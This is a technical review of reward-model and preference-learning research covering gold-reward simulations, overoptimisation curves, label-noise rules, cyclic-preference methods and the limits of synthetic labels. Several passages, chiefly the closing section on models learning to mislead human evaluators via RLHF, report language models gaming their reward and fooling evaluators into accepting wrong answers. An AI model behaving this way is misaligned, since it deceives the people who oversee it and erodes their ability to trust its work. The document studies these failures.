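Nobody knows a language-model judge's true preferences, so it is hard to tell whether its cycles are errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a reward that defines the true preferences. They use it to label the comparisons and again to grade whatever they train on those labels.

### How the design works

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose the reward. For text this is usually a gold reward model, and for simulated robots it is the task's own formula.
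2. Collect pairs of answers, or pairs of short clips of behaviour, and label each pair from the reward. The label either always goes to the higher score or is a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability.
3. Train a reward model on the labels alone.
4. Optimise a language model or a robot controller against the trained reward model.
5. Score the result with the reward from step 1.

A known reward also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained the same models on the same comparisons with and without label noise. Researchers can't do this with human labels because they can't remove the annotators' noise.

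### Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves

The leading case is the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, who wanted a formula for how true quality changes as optimisation continues. They measured optimisation by KL divergence, the average log-ratio between an answer's probability under the optimised model and under the starting model. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

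best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n quality would peak at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

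Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and beyond that more data raised the gold score. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result depended on their settings.

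Simple noise in the reward model would not cause this fall in quality. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent random error, harder optimisation would still raise the gold score, but by less than the reward model's score predicted. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training comparisons, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold.

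Aouad and colleagues recently extended the study to ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

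### Do human judgments follow the same curves?

The rise and fall also appears when people judge the outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) optimised summaries increasingly hard against a reward model trained on human comparisons and had people judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's score kept rising. AlpacaFarm found the same pattern with human labels and human evaluation. Neither experiment made nearly enough measurements to test Gao and colleagues' formulas.

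Most later work still uses simulated labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation used them, and its own more realistic test uses GPT-4o in place of human evaluators. Studies with simulated labels, including *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), usually justify the design with the analogy described earlier, in which a gold model can stand in for people because it is much larger than the models learning from it. The analogy holds only if people are like a reward model in every respect except size.

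Gao and colleagues name two ways in which this approach may fail, one of which is that the gold model and the models trained on its labels may share blind spots. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, optimisation will produce more of them and the gold score will rise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that part of its own measured advantage could reflect preferences inherited from the Qwen3 family, since its 32-billion-parameter gold model and its smaller reward models all come from that family. It suggests comparing the gold model with its version from before training on human votes, using the same pairs of answers.

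Overoptimisation can also arise because an annotator's label may not match what the annotator wants, for instance when an answer only looks correct. Simulations with a gold model leave this source out, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, however persuasive the answers become. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how large the mismatch can be. After training, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on programming tasks and by 6.0 to 9.4 points on question answering, but correctness barely improved. On programming, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

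### Noise in simulated labels

Researchers who want imperfect labels must choose a rule for the errors. The table shows how often a label contradicts the known reward under three common rules, depending on how far apart the two scores are.

| Rule | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the higher score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw from Bradley-Terry | 38% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
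| Reverse 10% of labels | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*RIME* (2024), a robotics method for learning from noisy preferences, describes other scripted labellers. One declares a tie when two clips have nearly equal rewards, and another skips the question when both clips are poor. The tie rule can make preferences intransitive without creating a cycle, as happened with the search workers.

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, errors become rare as the reward gap between two answers widens. This is plausible when the difference is easy to see, but unlike Xing's attention multiplier, the rule doesn't account for large differences that annotators miss.

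The amount of noise also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts the error rate for responses originally 1 point apart from 27% to 12%. With Aouad and colleagues' gold model, labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities favored the lower-scored response on 33.6% of pairs.

None of these rules can represent intransitive preferences or disagreements about values. Bradley-Terry labels may split 70 to 30 on a pair, but each label is an independent draw, so no simulated annotator consistently prefers short answers or religious answers across prompts.

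### How closely one simulator matches people

Dwaracherla and colleagues checked their simulated annotator against human labels on comparisons held out from training. Its reward model chose the same answer as the human annotator on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons and 74.8% of harmlessness comparisons.

The mismatches on the other quarter of the labels combine annotators' errors with the gold model's errors, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how much of each there is. If annotators err on 20% of comparisons, as the retest of ten people suggested, a gold model that was wrong on 8% of pairs would match 75% of their labels. If annotators err on 10%, the gold model would have to be wrong on 19% of pairs to match the same share.

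The simulator gives the same label twice only 62% of the time on average. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the changes mainly as differences between raters, because they think one rater would seldom change their answer to the same question. But the ten participants in the retest changed 32% of their own answers, which is evidence against this interpretation.

A repeat rate of 62% implies that the simulator picks the lower-scored answer on about a quarter of its draws. This is close to the share of human labels that its reward model failed to predict. The similarity is expected because Bradley-Terry training adjusts the scale of the scores until the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. The simulator therefore reproduces as random noise everything its reward model could not predict, including careless mistakes, differences in values, flaws that only experts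 notice and intransitive preferences. Its labels can look as noisy as human labels without having the same structure.

The simulator's 75% agreement with the labels is also a poor predictor of what training on it will produce. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained against it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

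### Scripted and crowd labels on three movement tasks

The most direct comparison of labels from a known reward with labels from people comes from robotics. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each task, one controller learned from a scripted labeller that always chose the clip with more reward, and another learned from a crowd's labels. Fifty people judged each pair of clips against a written description of the task. They could choose a clip, call the two equal or say that they could not tell, and the majority answer became the label.

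Each controller received ten rounds of 100 labels, with the last round at step 190,000 of 500,000. Metcalf and colleagues scored every controller with the task's formula, relative to a controller trained on the formula itself, whose score is set to 1. They ran a separate test after the first round, when both labellers had judged the same clips.

| Stage and labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
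| *Separate test after the first round* | | | |
| Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Share of identical labels | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| *Full training, up to the last round* | | | |
| Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| *Full training, after the last round* | | | |
| Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Crowd labels worked better than scripted ones at the very start of training. Early clips show mostly random movement, and the crowd often called them equal, whereas the scripted labeller always gave a full preference to the clip with more reward, however small the difference. The usual "perfect" labeller may therefore give less useful labels than people when both options are poor.

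The scripted labels did better at the end. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a controller once its behaviour is close to the target. But the crowd agreed with one another more as training went on, with Fleiss' kappa rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The experiment can't distinguish their explanation from another possibility, that people agreed on something other than what the formula rewards. The controller that learned "walk" from the crowd was running, with both feet off the ground at times. Because the formula both produced the scripted labels and graded the results, a controller that did what people wanted could still score poorly.

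Metcalf and colleagues also conclude that the two sets of labels don't need to agree closely for the controllers to perform similarly. They point to running, where only 58% of first-round labels matched but the scores were nearly equal. This is weak evidence, because running is the hardest task and even the controller trained on the formula had probably learned little by then. Standing is a better example, because it had the lowest label agreement of the three tasks over all of training, yet the two controllers scored 0.59 and 0.60 up to the last round. After the last round, however, standing also had the widest gap, 0.61 against 0.96, so agreement may matter more for the final result than for early progress.

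Keeping only the pairs on which the crowd agreed most did not help overall. Controllers trained on the 100 most agreed-upon pairs from the first round scored lower than those trained on 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and slightly higher for running (1.08 against 1.01). Controllers trained on the 100 least agreed-upon pairs scored lowest on every task, at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87. Pairs that the crowd found close evidently contain useful information that developers lose by discarding them.

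Metcalf and colleagues consider scripted labels good enough for developing methods but warn that conclusions about final performance may not carry over to people. They tested only one learning algorithm, so their results don't show whether scripted labels would rank several algorithms in the same order as human labels.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for one method on seven tasks. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most tasks differed by less than two points, but on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 with human labels, a gap like the one Metcalf and colleagues found.

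### When the generator matches the learner

In these experiments, a formula generates the labels and a learner assumes some formula when it interprets them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, showed how much depends on whether the two are the same. They compared two accounts of how a person chooses between clips:

- Partial return: the person prefers the clip with more total reward.
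- Regret: the person prefers the clip that falls less short of the best possible behaviour.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 50 on arrival, and can earn at most 40 from its starting point. In one clip it makes three moves toward the destination. In the other it moves away, back, and away again. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so partial return predicts an even split. After the first clip the van can still earn 43, so the regret is 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0. After the second it can still earn 39, so the regret is 40 − (−3 + 39) = 4. With a difference of 4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% preference for the first clip.

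Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery maps and labeled each learner's training data using the model of human preference that the learner assumes. With 30 comparisons, the regret learner found a near-optimal route on 83 maps and the partial-return learner on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. These results show how well each learner would do if people behaved exactly as its model assumes.

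They then swapped the labels. Each learner did best on labels from its own account, and the regret learner did worse on partial-return labels than the partial-return learner did on regret labels. The winner depended on how the labels were generated, so a researcher with only one kind of label would have chosen the learner that matched it.

Labels from people can help decide between regret and partial return. Knox and colleagues taught participants the delivery task, with rewards expressed in dollars, and kept 1,812 comparisons from the 50 who showed that they understood it. The average loss in predicting their choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. Regret described the choices better, but neither described them well. On a typical comparison, a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 56%, and 0.62 corresponds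 to 54%. A more flexible formula fitted somewhat better, and it gave the value of a clip's starting point only about half the weight that regret does.

With at least 181 human comparisons, both learners always found near-optimal routes, and with fewer, the regret learner did so more often. The partial-return learner needed a second batch of comparisons to find near-optimal routes. Knox and colleagues collected this batch solely to improve that learner, and it included clips that ended early. On the first 1,437 comparisons alone, the partial-return learner's route was worse than random movement, while the regret learner's was close to optimal. Adding the same constant to the reward for every move does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so the labels did not determine whether a move costs money or earns it. A learner that wrongly infers that moves earn money will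 plan to keep moving instead of arriving.

A developer might instead train people to label in the way the learner expects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried this with both regret and partial return. Teaching people to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than leaving them untrained, but teaching them to judge by partial return gave comparatively poor results.

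Language-model experiments often use matched labels too. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' study and Aouad and colleagues' noisy condition, a gold reward model draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the learner assumes the same formula. Gao and colleagues' labels do not match the learner's formula because they always favour the higher score, and the researchers had to rescale their reward models' scores afterwards to correct for this.

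If every label comes from a single score, being able to represent cycles gives a learner no advantage, because any cycle it finds is noise. Comparisons between learners are therefore more informative when the labels come from several generators, including at least one that no learner assumes. Human labels are needed to show which generator best matches human preferences.

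## Methods for cyclic preferences and the data they are tested on

Researchers who expect cycles in human preferences have built learning methods that can represent them, and have usually built their own test data too. Some of these methods are preference models that predict the winner of each pair of answers without giving each answer a single score. Others address how to train a language model and what it should write when no answer beats all the others.

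### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback aims for a language model that no other model beats in head-to-head comparison. The field calls a model in training a policy, meaning the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. If π and π′ are two policies, the chance that an annotator prefers an answer from the first is

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(a) · π′(b) · P(a preferred to b)

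summed over all pairs of answers a and b. The goal is the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. Two copies of the same policy each win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that some policy always reaches that figure, and game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Dudík and colleagues and the name to Munos and colleagues in 2023.

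Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. A policy that always writes "rock" loses every time to one that always writes "paper". Now take a policy that writes each answer a third of the time, and count ties as half a win. Against it, "rock" wins

1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2

of the time, and so do "paper" and "scissors". No opponent can do better than 50%, so the one-third mixture is the equilibrium. If the shares shift to 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, a policy that always writes "paper" wins 55% of the time.

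The shares are equal only because the winning margins are equal. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so C gets two thirds and A and B get one sixth each. Because C's share is so large, a policy that always writes A, the answer with the most wins overall, wins no more than half the time against this mix.

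Voting theorists knew this solution as the maximal lottery long before language models were trained on preference data. A maximal lottery picks the winner of an election at random, with probabilities chosen so that voters would not, on balance, prefer any other lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that Nash learning arrives at the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery gives it a probability of one.

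A lottery avoids favouring one answer arbitrarily, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Whichever answer the model writes, two of the three voters whose rankings rotate would have preferred another.

### Training by self-play

Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so the usual algorithms have the policy play against itself. It writes several answers (five in the experiments by Huang and colleagues), and the algorithm works out how often each would beat the others. Training then makes the frequent winners more probable and the losers less so, roughly according to

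new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π))

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy currently writes "rock" 50% of the time, "paper" 30% and "scissors" 20%. Against this policy their win rates are 45%, 65% and 40%. With η = 1 the shares become 47%, 35% and 18%.

As "paper" becomes more common, "scissors" starts to win, and the policy can circle the equilibrium without settling. The standard guarantee therefore covers the average of all the policies produced during training, and using that average would mean storing every version of the model. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) solve this with a trial step in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. The algorithm updates the policy provisionally, measures win rates against the provisional version, then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates for the real update. They prove that the final policy itself converges.

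Their fastest guarantee applies to a game that penalizes each player for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, a three-answer cycle ends in equal thirds only if the starting model already wrote the three answers equally often. A weaker penalty brings the policy closer to the true equilibrium, but Tiapkin and colleagues find that plain self-play may then become unstable, so they add a second penalty for moving too far from recent versions of the policy.

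Every version of self-play needs preferences between pairs of answers that the policy has just written, and researchers usually get them from a model. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the "ground truth preference" is a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on public comparisons. They note that human annotators could replace it.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply the approach to image generators, citing rock-paper-scissors preferences as the reason. Their derivation requires each image's win rate against the current policy. Because that is hard to compute, they train on pairs of one preferred and one rejected image. The loss gives each image one number, based on its probability under the new model and two earlier ones, and predicts the winner from the difference between these numbers. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so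 the loss cannot represent a cycle, although the theory behind it can.

### Scoring pairs with vectors

A model that reads both answers together can represent cycles, but comparing 100 answers then takes 4,950 readings. The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the paper that first built cycles from UltraFeedback, needs only 100. It reads each answer once and gives it a vector of two or more numbers. In two dimensions, if answer A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and answer B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that A beats B are

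s(A, B) = λ · (a₂b₁ − a₁b₂)

where λ is a positive number that depends only on the prompt. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should. The vectors have length 1, so each answer is a point on a circle and the formula becomes λ times the sine of the angle from B to A.

Place A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°. Each answer is then 120° ahead of the one it beats:

- s(A, B) = λ · sin 120° = 0.87λ
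- s(B, C) = λ · sin 120° = 0.87λ
- s(C, A) = λ · sin(−240°) = 0.87λ

With λ = 1, each answer in the cycle beats the next 70% of the time, and with λ = 1.6 it does so 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores could only predict 50% for every pair in such a cycle.

Without the length restriction, the Bradley-Terry model is a special case where the first coordinate is always 1 and the second is the answer's score, so that s(A, B) is the difference between the scores. Adding dimensions adds more circles, whose contributions are summed, and with enough circles the model can reproduce any pattern of win rates.

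One circle can't represent both a cycle among answers A, B and C and a fourth answer, D, that beats all three. D would need A, B and C within the half-circle behind it, but answers within half a circle have a single order and so can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues show that adding a second circle makes both possible. They also argue that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough, but their proof rules out only one way of placing the vectors.

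Their alternative, the hybrid reward-cyclic model, keeps an ordinary score r and adds the vector term:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

If A, B and C each have a score of 0, D has a score of 2, and the cyclic term stays between −1 and 1, D beats each of the others at least 73% of the time, whatever cycle the vectors produce.

### How researchers build the cycles

Zhang and colleagues build cycles from UltraFeedback in which a different criterion decides each pair. The table gives an invented example of ratings that would form such a cycle.

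| Answer | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

The researchers' labelling rule produces a cycle because A beats B on instruction-following, B beats C on honesty, and C beats A on truthfulness. But A has the highest total, and B is no better than A on any criterion, so an annotator might well prefer A to both B and C.

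People sometimes switch criteria in this way, as Tversky's employer does, so they could have this pattern of preferences. But the data don't show that anyone has it for these answers, because the ratings came from GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues still describe their accuracy measure as the share of human preferences predicted correctly.

They made four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one of UltraFeedback's four criteria. Huang and colleagues use the same method, with and without a dominant fourth answer.

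Maura-Rivero and colleagues invent voters instead of constructing ratings. Each voter has a fixed ranking of red, green and blue, and the prompt is a question about which of the three is their favourite colour. To produce the training comparisons, they draw a random voter and a random pair of colours 2,048 times. For the cyclic case, the population consists of three equal groups whose rankings are rotations of one another.

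### Results on the constructed cycles

On the four UltraFeedback sets, the general preference model predicted 100% of the labels correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The test pairs were not in the training data, but their prompts were. The result therefore shows that the model can represent cycles, which its formula already implies, but not that it can predict them on new prompts.

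A single score can't do much better than the reward model did, because a strict ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, or 66.7%.

On the sets with a fourth, dominant answer, Huang and colleagues found that the models learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned the three pairs that involve the dominant answer and still guessed on the other three. It then rose toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner and reached higher final accuracy than a general preference model with four dimensions. A general preference model with two dimensions never learned the cycle.

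The hybrid model has one part for a ranking and one for a cycle, and this data contains only a ranking and a cycle. The comparison has the same weakness as the delivery-route experiments, in which each learner did best on labels generated from its own model of preferences.

In the colour experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B by standard reinforcement learning on a reward model and another by a self-play method that Swamy and colleagues published in 2024. For the population with cyclic preferences, the self-play copy wrote each colour about a third of the time. The other copy wrote green every time, and the researchers expect that the colour it settles on is arbitrary. Here too, the result confirms the theory on preferences designed to fit it.

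### Results on ordinary benchmarks

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained the general preference model on about 80,000 comparisons and reported large gains on this benchmark. Huang and colleagues later trained the same kinds of model on data from the same collection. The table shows the average scores with Gemma 2B as the base model.

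| Preference model | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| General preference model, 2 dimensions | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| General preference model, 4 dimensions | 80.43 | 80.79 |
| Hybrid reward-cyclic model, 2 + 1 dimensions | n/a | 82.20 |

The general preference model scored nearly the same in both studies, but the Bradley-Terry baseline scored almost five points higher in the second. The two-dimensional general preference model's lead over the baseline fell from 5.5 points to 1.2, so most of the original gain seems to have come from a weak baseline. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, its lead was under a point in both studies.

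RewardBench 2 is a harder successor, in which the model has to pick the right answer out of four.

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General preference model, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid reward-cyclic model, 2 + 1 dimensions | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid reward-cyclic model, 4 + 1 dimensions | 57.12 | 70.67 |

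The general preference model did worse than Bradley-Terry in three of four settings. The hybrid model did better in all four, beating the best baseline by 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. These gains are small for a benchmark of this size. Each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, based on question counts inferred from the scores, although testing every model on the same questions removes part of that noise. Huang and colleagues report one figure per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

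The gains in trained language models are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues compared language models trained with a general preference model and with a Bradley-Terry model in 12 settings on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The general preference model led to a higher win rate and longer answers in all 12, in one case 65% longer. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, it led to a lower win rate in 10 of the 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the general preference model may reward comprehensive answers. A simpler explanation is that it rewards length more than the Bradley-Terry model does.

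The hybrid model did better under the same correction. Huang and colleagues report 43.0% for the hybrid and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry when the preference model was built on Gemma, but 40.6% for both when it was built on Llama.

### What the gains could come from

Neither version of RewardBench can show a cycle. The first has two answers per item, and the second requires a right answer to beat three wrong ones, so a single score per answer could in principle get every item right. AlpacaEval can't show a cycle either, because it compares each model only with one fixed reference model. If a method that allows cycles scores higher on these tests, it can't be because it predicted cycles in them correctly. The method could benefit indirectly if its vectors fit contradictory training labels that would otherwise distort the scores, but they would fit annotators' mistakes in the same way.

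Huang and colleagues cite the Ties category of RewardBench 2 as evidence that the hybrid model handles complex preferences. The category contains questions with several acceptable answers, so it doesn't test cyclic preferences. Scores in it move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies about 102 questions, and the hybrid model beats the best baseline by one question with either base model.

Some of the gain may come from details that have little to do with cycles. The general preference model limits its vectors to length 1 and sets λ separately for each prompt. When Zhang and colleagues removed the length limit but kept λ, the Llama version's RewardBench score fell from between 91.4 and 91.9 to between 90.2 and 90.8, about the same as Bradley-Terry's 90.6. Both versions can represent cycles. On Gemma, removing the limit mostly raised the score. When Huang and colleagues made similar changes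 to the hybrid model, its average fell by up to 1.1 points in some settings and rose by up to 0.6 in others. The gains they report over the best baseline are 1.23 and 0.85 points.

The cyclic part of the hybrid model also seems to capture a good deal of the ordinary differences in quality between answers. It can be purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), with a length of 0.53 out of a possible 1. An average this far from zero gives some answers a consistent advantage across opponents, as a score would. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may capture some transitive signal.

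One of their experiments tests different weights for the score part and the cyclic part. Training runs for three rounds, and in round t the score part has a weight of 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part a weight of 1 − λ/√t, where this λ is a setting of the training schedule. The table lists the calculated weights for five of the settings they tried, with the resulting length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. The starting model scored 33.13%.

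| λ | Score part, rounds 1 to 3 | Cyclic part, rounds 1 to 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |
| 1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 40.62% |
| −1 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.42 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| −2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27% |

Huang and colleagues read this as support for learning the general ranking first and the cyclic preferences later. But with λ = 2, training rewarded answers for losing under the cyclic part in every round, and the result was within half a point of that from weighting both parts equally. If the cyclic part had captured preferences that mattered to the judge, reversing it should have done more harm.

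The bottom row is stranger, because the language model improved by four points even though training with λ = −2 rewarded low scores in every round. Only the cyclic part could have caused this improvement, so that part must have captured much of the ordinary difference between good and bad answers. The top three rows are too close to rank because the standard error on 805 instructions is nearly two points.

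A control could separate cycles from the other causes by adding a component to the Bradley-Terry model that has the same size, limits and dependence on the prompt but cannot produce a cycle. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a control or count how often their trained models predict a cycle among real answers.

The judge is another possible source. Language models grade all of these chatbot benchmarks, and their preferences and cycles differ from people's. Huang and colleagues had one person judge 500 of the pairs, and that person agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 88%. That agreement is high, but it comes from one person, so it is little evidence of whether a population's preferences contain cycles.

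Zhou and colleagues report "non-transitive behavior" in the fine-tuned Gemma model that served as their ground truth. One trained policy beat the reference model 71.9% of the time and another 72.8%, yet the first beat the second 53.6% of the time. These results rank the first policy above the second and both above the reference, so they don't form a cycle. They narrowly fail the strong standard of transitivity but meet the moderate one. As with the Arena votes, pooling many prompts could produce this failure without any cyclic preferences.

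### The case for using them anyway

Zhou and colleagues defend these methods on the grounds that a group's majority preferences can form cycles even if each person's preferences are transitive. A developer who doesn't know whether a group's preferences contain cycles could use a method that handles both cases. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to always give that answer, as an ordinary ranking would suggest. If there is a cycle, the model doesn't settle on an arbitrary answer within it.

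The benchmark results support the claim that allowing for cyclic preferences does little harm to performance. On RewardBench 2, the general preference model scored at worst 0.6 points below Bradley-Terry, and the hybrid model never scored below it.

Self-play training can also help when preferences contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a population in which two voters rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, but red has the higher average win rate, 70% against blue's 60%, because everyone prefers it to green. The model from standard training nearly always wrote "red", while the self-play model nearly always wrote "blue". When they removed green from the options, both models wrote "blue", so the standard model's answer had depended on an option that nobody ranked first.

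Whether "blue" is the better answer depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants majority rule would prefer it. But two of the five voters rank it last and nobody ranks "red" last, so a developer who wants an answer that everyone can accept might prefer the standard method's choice.

Using self-play to handle cyclic preferences also has drawbacks that the benchmarks understate. Self-play needs judgments on new pairs of answers in every round, so in practice the result depends on the model that supplies them. It also has a different target from reward maximization, even when preferences are perfectly transitive. Because a win rate can't exceed 100% while a reward score can keep rising, the two methods stop at different policies under the same penalty for drift, and no theorem shows which policy people would prefer.

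The protection is most useful where majority cycles are common and stable. The elections and votes described earlier suggest that they are rare in large groups, and many of the cycles in small panels are accidental. A preference model that can represent cycles will also fit the accidental ones. This does little harm if the answers involved are close in quality, because it then matters little which one the language model writes.

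## What an experiment without human labels can show

Many experiments on preference data involve no annotators, either to label the comparisons or to score the result. A researcher who concludes that the method would also work better with people has to assume four things:

1. The synthetic labels resemble human labels in the respects that matter to the method.
2. Methods that do better on synthetic labels also do better on human ones.
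3. Failures that occur with human feedback also occur in the simulation.
4. The final evaluation is independent of the source of the labels.

### Resemblance to human labels

Language-model judges agree with people most often when one answer is clearly better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports 70% agreement between GPT-4 and people when the two chatbots being compared were close in quality, and nearly 100% when they were far apart. Labels from these judges are good enough to test whether a method can learn to avoid plainly bad answers.

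In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o and a human examining committee graded several language models' answers to the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o's scores differed systematically from the committee's, even though it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. It missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found and commented mostly on surface features. A model trained on such grades could raise its score without making fewer legal errors.

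To reflect human feedback, labels for a method designed to handle cyclic preferences would need to contain the same cycles as people's labels, but no annotator expressed the cycles built from UltraFeedback.

### The order of methods

Simulated labels can predict which of two methods people will do better with. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an annotation screen that splits two long answers into short claims and links the similar ones. They first simulated annotators with adjustable amounts of random error. The new screen made the simulated choices more accurate, mainly when the annotator was uncertain. They then tested 160 people, whose accuracy was 4.7% higher with the new screen, and 6.4% higher when they were unsure of the answer. People also took 18 seconds longer on average with the new screen, which a simulation of accuracy doesn't measure. AlpacaFarm's noisy simulator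 likewise ranked its four training methods in the same order as human feedback did.

The ranking of methods can also change with the source of the labels. With AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than PPO, but the human results contradicted this. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, which learner did better depended on the formula that generated the labels.

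### Failures that depend on human mistakes

Overoptimisation appears with both gold reward models and people, so a simulation can reproduce at least the general pattern. But people sometimes accept wrong answers, which a gold model or a scripted labeller can't do, and a language model can learn to exploit that mistake.

The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer before and after training.

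| Task and source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness improved and the rate of wrongly accepted answers rose much less. An experiment with a perfect labeller resembles this condition, so it would miss most of the effect.

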